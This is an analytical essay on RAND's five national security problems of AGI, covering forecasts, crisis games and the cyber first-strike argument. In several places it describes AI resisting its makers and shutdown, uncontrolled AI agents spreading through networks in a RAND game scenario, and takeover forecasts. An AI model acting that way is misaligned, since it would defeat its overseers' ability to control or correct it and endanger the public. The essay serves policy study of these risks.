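# RAND's five hard national security problems of artificial general intelligence

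## The RAND paper and the terms it uses

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* is a short essay by Jim Mitre and Joel B. Predd of RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation that has long advised the US government on defence. RAND published it on 10 February 2025. Mitre and Predd use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI with human-level or superhuman ability across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They do not forecast whether or when anyone will build AGI. They name five problems that its arrival, or the race towards it, could create for American security, and they propose that any national strategy for AGI should address each one.

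Before joining RAND, Mitre spent more than a decade at the US Department of Defense and was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which sets out the Pentagon's priorities. Mitre headed RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division when the essay appeared, and in January 2026 became RAND's senior vice president and chief research officer, in charge of all its US-based research (RAND, 2026). Predd is a senior engineer who has worked at RAND since 2006 and studies the geopolitics of AI and competition with China, according to the speakers' biographies in the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard's notice for a talk on the essay, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*.

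The essay has the document number PE-A3691-4 and belongs to Expert Insights, a RAND series for perspectives on current policy issues. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) later proposed their own strategy in the same series, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Mitre and Predd report no experiment and give no probabilities. They argue from military history, the nuclear arms race and what a very capable AI could plausibly do. So the fair way to judge each of the five problems is to ask whether the mechanism makes sense, and then whether events since 2025 support it.

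### What counts as AGI

Mitre (2025) drew on the essay in written testimony to the US Senate, also titled *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, and defined AGI there as having "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks". This definition covers both how well a system performs and how many things it can do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) treated these as separate scales, which they named depth and breadth, in *Position*, a paper that classifies AI systems by level.

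The scales of depth and breadth help distinguish AGI from narrow AI and superintelligence. A chess program that beats every living player is narrow AI because it has great depth but almost no breadth, whereas AGI has both. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The RAND definition of AGI includes superhuman ability, so a superintelligence would also be an AGI, but an AGI that only matched people would not be a superintelligence.

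Mitre and Predd's definition does not specify how many tasks make "a wide variety", or whether the human in "human-level" is an average adult or a leading specialist. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report on simulated AI crises, acknowledged that people dispute the term. Some reserve it for AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person can. Others care more about how quickly a system could become superhuman. A model that outdoes experts at most work but fails at some ordinary task might be AGI by Mitre and Predd's definition, but would not be by the "every task" standard. RAND's own researchers have remained cautious. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, written with three RAND co-authors and published in November 2026, still described AGI as hypothetical.

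The vagueness of the term hurts the argument less than one might expect, because most of the argument does not depend on exactly when a system earns the label. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd conceded that the threshold is "unknown, potentially unknowable", and held that increasingly advanced AI will transform economies and militaries whether or not the leading companies have crossed it. Mitre opened the Senate testimony by supposing that a leading AI company announced a model able to do the work of one million programmers at the touch of a button, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Such a model would upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace even if it could only write code. Much of the danger comes from quantity, since a company with one capable model can run many copies of it, while a government can't hire a million elite programmers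 in an afternoon.

### The five problems

In the testimony, Mitre set out the problems in this order:

1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive military capability, for instance a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the enemy unable to strike back.
2. **Systemic shifts.** As states and their armed forces adopt AGI on a large scale, it might change the sources of national power and so alter the balance among them.
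3. **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that takes people without training through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
4. **Artificial entities with agency.** An AGI might behave with enough autonomy to count as an independent actor in world affairs, and might work against the intentions of its makers or resist their attempts to turn it off.
5. **Instability.** The race to build AGI might itself set off a conflict, because governments will act on what they believe about a rival's progress and intentions.

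Instability is the only one of the five problems that does not require AGI to exist. A government only has to believe that AGI is possible, that its first owner will gain a lasting lead, and that a rival is close to having it, and the danger is just as real if all three beliefs are wrong.

Mitre and Predd intended the list partly as a common language. Specialists in bioterrorism, military competition with China and the control of AI systems tend to have different worries and propose different remedies, and a debate among them can easily turn into an argument about whose worry is the real one. People can use the five named problems to say which ones a policy addresses and which it doesn't.

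The other intended use is as a rubric, a checklist for marking someone's work. Mitre offered the five problems to the senators for this purpose while the Department of Defense was drafting a new National Defense Strategy. The problems are not weighted, so a planner learns what to ask of a strategy but not how much progress against a wonder weapon would justify a greater risk of instability. In a briefing on 10 June 2025 to the Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a US Defense Department programme, Mitre did stress that progress on one problem may undermine work on another, according to the summary in SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025).

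### The programme behind the essay, and its audience

The essay came out of RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which Mitre and Predd say began in December 2023. They built it around the question of how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. They brought in technologists, strategists, diplomats, economists, philosophers and regional specialists, and they say that debate and disagreement drive the work. The initiative has since become its own research centre, the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, and RAND lists Predd as its director.

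RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* states that the centre is funded by RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts. Donors to the work that Smith and colleagues reported included Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom had funded research on catastrophic risks from AI for years. RAND says that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. A reader who accepts this may still want to know that some of the donors were already convinced that someone should plan for AGI.

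Mitre presented the argument to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee on 25 March 2025, six weeks after the essay appeared. In RAND's video about the testimony, Mitre also urged the government to follow the technology closely, experiment with it and prepare for contingencies. The day after the testimony, The Washington Times (2025) reported that RAND was warning lawmakers to prepare for AI "wonder weapons" in cyberspace. The focus on the most dramatic of the five problems is understandable, but it can easily obscure the other four.

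Mitre and Predd spoke about the essay at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on 28 May 2025, two weeks before the SMA briefing. Predd discussed it again on a podcast about relations between the United States and China, hosted by Faggella (*RAND’s Joel Predd*). *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (RAND, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND's initiative and Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, came out in September. It addresses the last of the five problems and considers, among other things, whether the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous one. The following February, RAND posted another public discussion between Mitre and Predd, *The Geopolitics of AGI* (2026).

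RAND researchers have also moved from naming problems to proposing strategies. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compared six archetypes for a national AI strategy. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, tried to turn a polarised argument into concrete plans. In the September newsletter *Import AI 473*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summed up another RAND strategy's advice as spending money now to keep American options open.

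Most of this activity comes from RAND or from hosts who invited its staff to speak. It is good evidence that people who make and study security policy are interested in the five problems, but much weaker evidence that outsiders have tested the reasoning and found it sound.

### The Day After AGI exercises

The same programme runs a long series of crisis games, the Day After AGI exercises, on a platform that RAND calls Infinite Potential. The reports on the games all take their main title from the platform's name. The format comes from an older RAND method, the "Day After" exercise. The programme uses games because Smith and colleagues think the effects of AGI are so large and uncertain that the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly by legislating or planning ahead. They think it will more likely react to one incident after another, in which case it helps to have rehearsed.

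A game takes two hours and needs ten to sixteen players, who do not have to prepare. In the standard version, they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convened the meeting. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on what has happened. They question the expert, weigh options their fictional staffs have drafted, and agree on advice for the President. The scenario then jumps forward, usually to something worse, and the players advise again and critique their earlier advice.

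Notetakers record all of this. RAND analysts compare the notes from several runs of a scenario and look for the judgments that the players' advice depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they thought somebody should have written beforehand.

In Robot Insurgency, the scenario that Smith and colleagues reported on, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. One week later in game time, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's computer systems. In the first turn, some players suspected China and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Others suspected a rogue AI and wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The players realised that the United States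 could hardly do both.

RAND has used the format for very different crises. The first published report, *Infinite Potential* by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), covered Two Moonshots, a scenario in which China launches a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within a year and an American company then announces that it has already done so. For another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants on a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Sytsma and three co-authors analysed 26 games about economic disruption, with players from business and civil society as well as government. By October 2025 the team had run 52 games across nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours according to Girven, who works on the series. The centre now says it has run hundreds of games.

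The games show which facts informed people ask for first in a crisis of this kind, where they disagree, and which of their options turn out to exclude each other. The clash over China in Robot Insurgency is a useful finding because a government could work on it now, for example by getting faster at tracing AI-enabled attacks. But the game's design had some influence on this result. The scenario withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn, so it is not surprising that the players put attribution near the top of their list of needs.

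The games provide no evidence about how likely any of these events is. Players learn that rogue agents caused the attack because RAND wrote it into the briefing, and their alarm is not evidence that real agents could do this. Girven gives the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". People tend to lose sight of that distinction once a vivid scenario becomes public. Lawson (2026) made that complaint in *The Day After 2* about similar rehearsals inside AI companies, arguing that news media treat the scenario itself as a sign of the threat, as they had during thirty years of warnings about cyber catastrophe.

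The choice of players also matters. By Smith and colleagues' figures, the four runs of Robot Insurgency had 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had a single official among twelve players, and another had only officials. RAND found many of the officials through their work on AI policy or their expressed interest in it, so the groups probably took the premise more seriously than a real cabinet would. The team also made small changes to the scenario between runs. Smith and colleagues do not claim to have identified the best policies from four games, and they intend to wait for many more runs of each scenario before trying.

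## Why the paper plans for AGI without predicting it

Mitre and Predd ask the US government to spend money and attention on a technology whose arrival they decline to forecast. Planners normally want to know how likely a threat is and when it will come, so this can look like an evasion. But there is an argument behind it, with three premises:

1. AGI is technically credible.
2. Its consequences would be profound.
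3. Nobody can know in advance when it will arrive, what form it will take, or which system will cross the threshold.

The paper concludes that the government should prepare for a range of futures and avoid a strategy that works in only one of them. Mitre told the senators that although people hotly debate the pace of progress, AGI is plausible and would matter so much that the security community should plan for it. A workshop of the Canadian think tank CIGI, described in *AI National Security Scenarios*, also concluded that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Frelinger and Mueller used similar reasoning in their RAND strategy, which aims to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes.

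Armies plan for wars they don't predict, and people insure their houses without forecasting a fire. But homeowners and the insurers who set their premiums know roughly how often houses burn down. A government that doesn't estimate the probability of AGI can't easily tell whether it is spending too much or too little on protection against it.

### The comparison with nuclear fission

Mitre and Predd explain the uncertainty by comparing AI with nuclear physics. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Physicists in several countries soon saw that a chain reaction in uranium might make a bomb, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about it. AI models in early 2025 were improving quickly, but in Mitre and Predd's view nobody could trace a similar route from the next model to a specific weapon that would win a war. On this reasoning,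 the government had good grounds to prepare for AGI but much weaker grounds for a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

The route from fission to a bomb looks clearer now than it did then. Einstein said in his letter that the bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 might be enough, far less than the first uranium bomb needed. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the scientists and strategists of the early nuclear age, recounts that German officials considered a sprint for the bomb and decided against it. They expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg, their leading scientist, could not guarantee success.

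The physicists of 1939 knew which weapon to worry about, but not whether anyone could build it in time. This supports Mitre and Predd's comparison with regard to the form of the danger. It gives less support to a contrast between a predictable bomb and an unpredictable AI, because the bomb's timing was also uncertain.

The comparison is weaker still as a guide to what a government should do. In 1939 governments had to decide whether to start a large weapons programme. By 2025 private companies were already racing to build AGI for their own reasons, and Mitre said in RAND's video that the government's not developing the technology itself was a difficulty. A company trying to make AI better at programming could produce a dangerous capability without anyone having planned a route to a weapon. The lack of a clear route is therefore a good reason not to launch a crash programme for a particular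 weapon, but it gives little assurance that dangerous capabilities won't emerge.

The nuclear story is also a warning that people can understand how a weapon works without knowing how close a rival is to building it. The scientists who urged America to build the bomb wrongly believed that they were racing Hitler.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Two months after the RAND essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a very different view of AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Both changed the world, but people stayed in control of them and took a long time to put them to use. The essay treats inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products as separate stages. Each stage has its own limits on how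 fast it can go, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society.

They disagree with RAND less than one might expect about whether AGI is credible. They consider superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive it, and they reject the idea of a sudden leap in ability. But they also describe a future with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and they don't claim that progress will stop there. Their argument doesn't rule out AGI as Mitre and Predd define it.

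Their challenge to the second premise is more serious. If change takes decades, institutions have time to adjust, and a government that prepares for sudden upheaval is preparing for the wrong thing. This objection is strongest against the problem of systemic shifts, which depends on wide adoption, and weaker against some of the others. A terrorist needs only one capable model, and an AI agent that escapes its operators could do harm before hospitals and banks have reorganised around AI.

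Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that preparation can do harm. They think drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, since the main dangers would then be familiar ones such as inequality. If a government licensed only two or three companies to build advanced AI, it might keep the technology from terrorists, but it would also give those companies enormous power. In their case for planning, Mitre and Predd focus on the dangers of being unprepared and say much less about the harm of preparing for something that never happens. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to many kinds of shock, and they treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

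Their position has since moved closer to RAND's. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, and set out its outlook in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of AI's effects, but they now also want to ask whether that change could be faster. For instance, AI may find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years, so they want to ask whether the trials could be sped up. If governments and firms can remove such bottlenecks, then whether AI's effects take "decades" depends partly on what they choose to do, and planners should be careful about relying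 on that timescale.

Kapoor and colleagues still have one large doubt about AI's abilities. Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and the researchers see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. RAND's definition of AGI covers a wide variety of cognitive tasks, surely including many that nobody can mark with an answer key. This gap is therefore a reason to doubt that AGI has arrived, but a weaker reason to doubt that it is credible, since the researchers expect rapid improvement and plan to repeat the test on better models.

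Mitre and Predd think a government whose plans assume AGI won't happen runs an unacceptable risk of being "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives".

This is a persuasive argument against having no plan at all. A playbook for a rogue AI crisis costs very little compared with the harm it might limit, so even someone who gives AGI a 5 percent chance should want one. The argument is much less persuasive when the preparations are expensive or harmful. It also doesn't really answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who present their forecast as the median outcome and admit that they can't be certain of it. The same reasoning applies to a severe pandemic or a war over Taiwan, which are also credible and would also be profound. The government can't spend without limit on all of these threats, and it needs at least a rough idea of their probabilities to rank them.

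### What a two-year and a fifteen-year horizon would buy

Timing matters because some preparations take much longer than others, and some go out of date. Suppose AGI will arrive in either two years or fifteen, and the government can afford only one of three programmes.

The first programme is an emergency package of crisis teams, playbooks and quick security upgrades at AI companies. It would be ready within a year, but most of it would be obsolete in fifteen years. The second would take eight years to replace the ageing software in power grids and weapons, leaving fewer flaws for a hostile AI to attack. The third is a permanent office of technical staff who test new models and tell officials what the models can do. The table gives invented figures, in billions of dollars, for the harm each programme would prevent.

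| Programme | AGI in two years | AGI in fifteen years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Emergency package | 30 | 5 |
| New software | 0 | 60 |
| Testing office | 25 | 25 |

Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives in two years. The expected benefit of the emergency package is 30*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 25*p*. For the new software it is 60(1 − *p*), and for the testing office it is always 25. The software is the best choice when *p* is below about 58 percent, the testing office is best between 58 and 80 percent, and the emergency package is best above 80 percent.

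The example supports Mitre and Predd up to a point. A planner doesn't need a date, or even an exact value of *p*, to choose well. A planner who had no idea what *p* was and wanted above all to avoid the worst result would pick the testing office because it always prevents at least $25 billion of harm, and preparing for a range of futures follows roughly the same logic.

But people rarely know so little. Someone who thinks *p* is 20 percent should expect $48 billion of benefit from the software, and choosing the testing office because it works in both futures would give up almost half of that. A real government can divide its money among all three programmes, but it still has to decide on the shares. How long it can wait depends on the horizon. It could spend two years on research before committing itself if it had fifteen years left, but not if it had only two.

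So the third premise, that nobody can know when AGI will arrive, is true but supports the argument less than it seems to. It is still possible to have some idea of whether AGI is more likely in two years or in fifteen, and a great deal of money depends on the answer.

### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

*AI 2027*, published two months after the RAND essay, is probably the best-known forecast of rapid progress. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027, which they considered the single most likely year, although their median dates were later. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, has revised its forecasts several times since.

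In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

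Less than three months later, they changed their forecasts a lot. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. A company would choose such a system with no human researchers over the world's best researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The second milestone would easily satisfy the RAND definition of AGI, but the first might not, since an AI could be superb at AI research and poor at much else.

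The same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the defence news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027.

Much of the AI Futures Project's November revision is based on a single study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed around 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was progressing at about 1.7 times its historical pace. Even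 the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4 percent.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

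The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a less dramatic explanation in a thread on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, doubled its rate of progress in 2024 when it began training models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same one-time boost a year later, with AI assistance contributing little. The next year or so should help settle this, because progress should keep getting faster if AI is speeding up its own development, but hold steady at its new, faster rate if nostalgebraist is right.

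A second piece of evidence comes from OpenAI, which published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own computer code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, which it is trained to do before it is taught to be a useful assistant. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

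This result is striking, but it comes from a small amount of data, and there are other reasons to be careful with it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, another pseudonymous LessWrong writer, pointed out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training. The sudden improvement may be a backlog of ordinary human research producing results all at once. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stressed that loss also leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent way to forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage.

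Broader measures of ability don't show the same break either. The Swedish news site Techkoll (2026), in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, reported METR's tentative explanation for the gap: models differ in how well they use the chance to produce longer outputs. The larger difficulty for a military planner is that nobody has a formula for converting a given loss into, say, the ability to disable an enemy's missile command, whereas physicists in 1940 could at least try to calculate a critical mass.

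Informed people still disagree after seeing the same evidence. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) surveys the reactions, thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised, though, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless there is a slowdown. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

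Past accuracy doesn't clearly show whose forecasts to trust, but it gives reason to doubt that predictions of early AGI are just hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies overestimated it only slightly.

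### Planning without a date when many people have one

The AI Futures Project's year of revisions is good evidence for Mitre and Predd's caution. A strategy based on the *AI 2027* scenario would have looked too hasty in February 2026, and one based on the August forecast would have looked too relaxed by November. If serious forecasters who publish their methods and check their own predictions can be this surprised within three months, a defence plan that takes years to carry out shouldn't depend on their latest median forecast.

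Mowshowitz expects AGI far sooner than most governments do, yet his advice is much the same as the paper's. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. Planning without a predicted date is therefore useful both to people who expect AGI soon and to people who make no prediction.

This approach is less adequate than it used to be, though. In the worked example, someone who agreed with Mowshowitz would probably set *p* high enough to favour the testing office or the emergency package. Someone who expected slow change, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, would buy the software, which is a form of resilience. Much of the apparent disagreement about policy is really about *p*, and a planner who declines to estimate *p* cannot take part in it.

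The gap is widest over whether to slow AI down, the most drastic choice. Lifland and colleagues think their forecast makes it urgent to pause or pace development, because they don't expect companies to be able to align a superhuman researcher by 2027. Mowshowitz hasn't seen any plan that would make a superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well. If they are right, good preparation for AGI arriving within two years may mainly mean preventing it from arriving that soon. Someone who expected AGI in fifteen years would see a pause very differently, since it would mean giving up the benefits of better AI in the meantime.

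A government can use forecasts without relying on any one of them. It could decide now which expensive steps it will take if certain evidence appears, and watch for that evidence. If research accelerated for another year at several companies, and AI agents began to produce papers that expert reviewers accepted, the government would have reason to buy the emergency package at once. If progress at Anthropic and OpenAI became steady, it could start work on the power grid.

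## Weapons that give a decisive first-mover advantage

The first of the five problems is the wonder weapon, a capability that could appear suddenly. A government that plans without knowing when AGI will arrive has most to fear from such a capability, because it would have very little time to respond.

### What separates a wonder weapon from a better one

A wonder weapon would take away the other side's ability to fight back, or make fighting back pointless. A fighter aircraft with a longer-range missile is only a better weapon. It wins more air battles, but the other side can still build more aircraft or concentrate on the ground war.

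German propaganda promised *Wunderwaffen* ("wonder weapons") in the later years of the Second World War. One was the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, which the Allies could not shoot down. Germany began firing V-2s at London and other cities in September 1944 but had lost the war by the following May. The American atomic bomb of 1945 comes closer to being a decisive weapon, because Japan had no means of answering it. Yet the United States, which had a monopoly on the bomb until the Soviet test of August 1949, could not use it to keep the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe.

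For AGI to produce a wonder weapon, five things must all be true:

1. **A sudden gain in ability.** The capability improves too quickly for rivals to see it coming and prepare.
2. **A decisive military effect.** It settles a war, or the threat of it does.
3. **Fast adoption.** The armed forces turn a clever model into a working operation while it still gives them an edge. Mitre told the senators that adopting a technology has usually mattered more than inventing it.
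4. **A lead that lasts.** Rivals don't acquire the same capability, or a defence against it, before its owner can use it.
5. **No effective retaliation.** The victim can't do enough damage in return to make the attack a mistake.

A capability that meets four of these conditions may still be very dangerous, but its owner couldn't count on winning outright.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* lists the usual candidates for such a weapon. An AGI might carry out a cyberattack that fully disarms the enemy, make the battlefield or the enemy's nuclear arsenal completely visible, or outthink human commanders in war and politics. According to the essay, nobody can predict exactly what such a weapon would look like, almost by definition. This makes the idea hard to refute, so it is more useful to examine one candidate closely. A disarming cyberattack is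 the best choice because software can improve suddenly and spread within hours. By contrast, finding every hidden missile submarine would probably also require building new sensors and putting them in the sea.

### The splendid first cyber strike

In Mitre's main example, a state has a model that can do the work of a million elite programmers. Finding an unknown flaw in well-made software takes rare skill, so even a powerful state can now study only a small share of its enemy's systems. With the model, the state could study nearly all of them at once, prepare a way to disable each, and then disable them together before the enemy understood what was happening.

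The phrase "splendid first strike" comes from Cold War nuclear strategy, where it meant destroying the enemy's nuclear forces before they could launch. Mitre described a narrower cyber version to the senators, an attack that "completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike". A country that lost all its cyber weapons would still have its missiles, submarines and soldiers. To be decisive, the strike would have to disable those too, or the attacker would have to trust the victim not to answer a cyberattack with bombs. That would be an enormous gamble, because a nuclear power whose networks had just failed might reasonably think that a nuclear attack was about to follow.

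The intended victim could also use AI to find and repair its own flaws. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 further claims about its character, then considered how AI would affect each one. Lohn found no single answer to whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

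In a splendid first strike, the attacker has to destroy every weapon the defender could retaliate with, because the defender needs only one to survive. This is the reverse of the well-known argument for the attacker, which is true of thieves and spies, that a defender has to stop every attack while the attacker needs to succeed only once.

### How many systems have to fail

Disabling all of a country's retaliatory systems is difficult even when an attack on any one of them is very likely to succeed. Suppose a hypothetical country has 100 such systems, and an attacker can disable each with probability 0.99. If success against one has no bearing on success against another, the chance of disabling all of them is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. With 300 systems, it is about 0.05.

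If an attacker had to disable 300 systems, a weapon that works 99 times out of 100 would probably leave at least one intact. For a 95 percent chance of disabling them all, the weapon would have to fail less than once in 5,800 attempts.

But real systems often aren't independent. They may run the same operating system, use the same network equipment or depend on the same supplier. Suppose the 300 systems fall into ten groups of 30, and every system in a group has the same flaw, so the attack disables either the whole group or none of it. The attacker has to succeed only ten times, and the chance of complete success rises to about 0.90. If all 300 share one flaw, the chance is 0.99.

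| What the defender has | Chance that everything fails |
|---|---:|
| 100 independent systems | 37% |
| 300 independent systems | 5% |
| 300 systems in ten groups, with one shared flaw per group | 90% |
| 300 systems that all share one flaw | 99% |
| 300 systems that all share one flaw, plus five unrelated systems | 3% |

The last row assumes that the five extra systems have nothing in common with the others or with each other, perhaps because they are old and not networked, and that the attacker has only a 50 percent chance of disabling each one. Those five protect the defender far more than the other 300 do.

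The number of weapons therefore matters much less than the number of separate ways they can fail. A million AI programmers would be most dangerous if they found a single weakness that all the systems share, and Lohn's list of claims about cyber conflict includes the internet's "common mode failures", in which one fault affects many systems. The example also suggests that keeping a few means of retaliation as different as possible from the rest would be a fairly cheap defence.

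How much a force that survives an attack reassures its country depends on the type of force. A single submarine with nuclear missiles could destroy many cities, while a single team of hackers might achieve little.

### Why cyberattacks have rarely decided anything

Strategists have expected decisive cyberattacks for decades, but these have mostly not happened. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper in the same RAND series as Mitre and Predd's essay, gave three reasons: attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, complicated secrecy rules have hindered them, and they have never had enough experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer thinks the shortage of experts has been the main obstacle to strategic results, and that AI agents will significantly expand the strategic potential of cyber operations,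 mainly by easing that shortage.

This supports an important part of Mitre's example, since a million programmers at the touch of a button would end the shortage. AI has already made expertise less scarce. The security firm Irregular found that leading models scored close to zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 but solved 60 percent of them by late autumn, according to Just Security, a website on law and security policy. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people. In an earlier RAND study, participants with AI assistance had still struggled, and the gain from the AI was too small to be statistically significant. By April 2026, AI agents had made offensive cyber abilities much more widely available, even to people with no special expertise.

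Sulmeyer's analysis gives less support to the idea of a *splendid* strike, because such a strike depends on prediction. Suppose the attacker believes that each attack has a 0.99 probability of working when the real figure is 0.95. Against 100 independent systems, the chance of complete success is about 0.6 percent, not the 37 percent the attacker expects. The attacker can't easily discover this mistake beforehand, since a full rehearsal on the enemy's live networks would probably reveal the plan. AI might help by building replicas of those networks and attacking them thousands of times, but the available intelligence would limit the replicas' accuracy. A more capable model also doesn't change the secrecy rules, which governments write.

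A cyberattack could do much more damage than the small ones of the past without being a wonder weapon. An AI-assisted campaign that cut power to several cities for a month would have strategic effects of the kind Sulmeyer expects, but the victim could still retaliate.

The findings of Sperisen and colleagues also weaken the wonder weapon argument. If novices can use AI agents for offensive work, many states can too. Such agents make the world more dangerous without giving any one country a decisive lead.

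RAND has a crisis game on the subject called Cyber Surprise. In October 2025, Girven listed it among the Day After AGI scenarios that did not yet have a published report. Like RAND's other games, it can't show whether a disarming strike would work.

### Mythos and the classified systems

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a US Senate hearing that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. Warner attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency. The tool was Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first.

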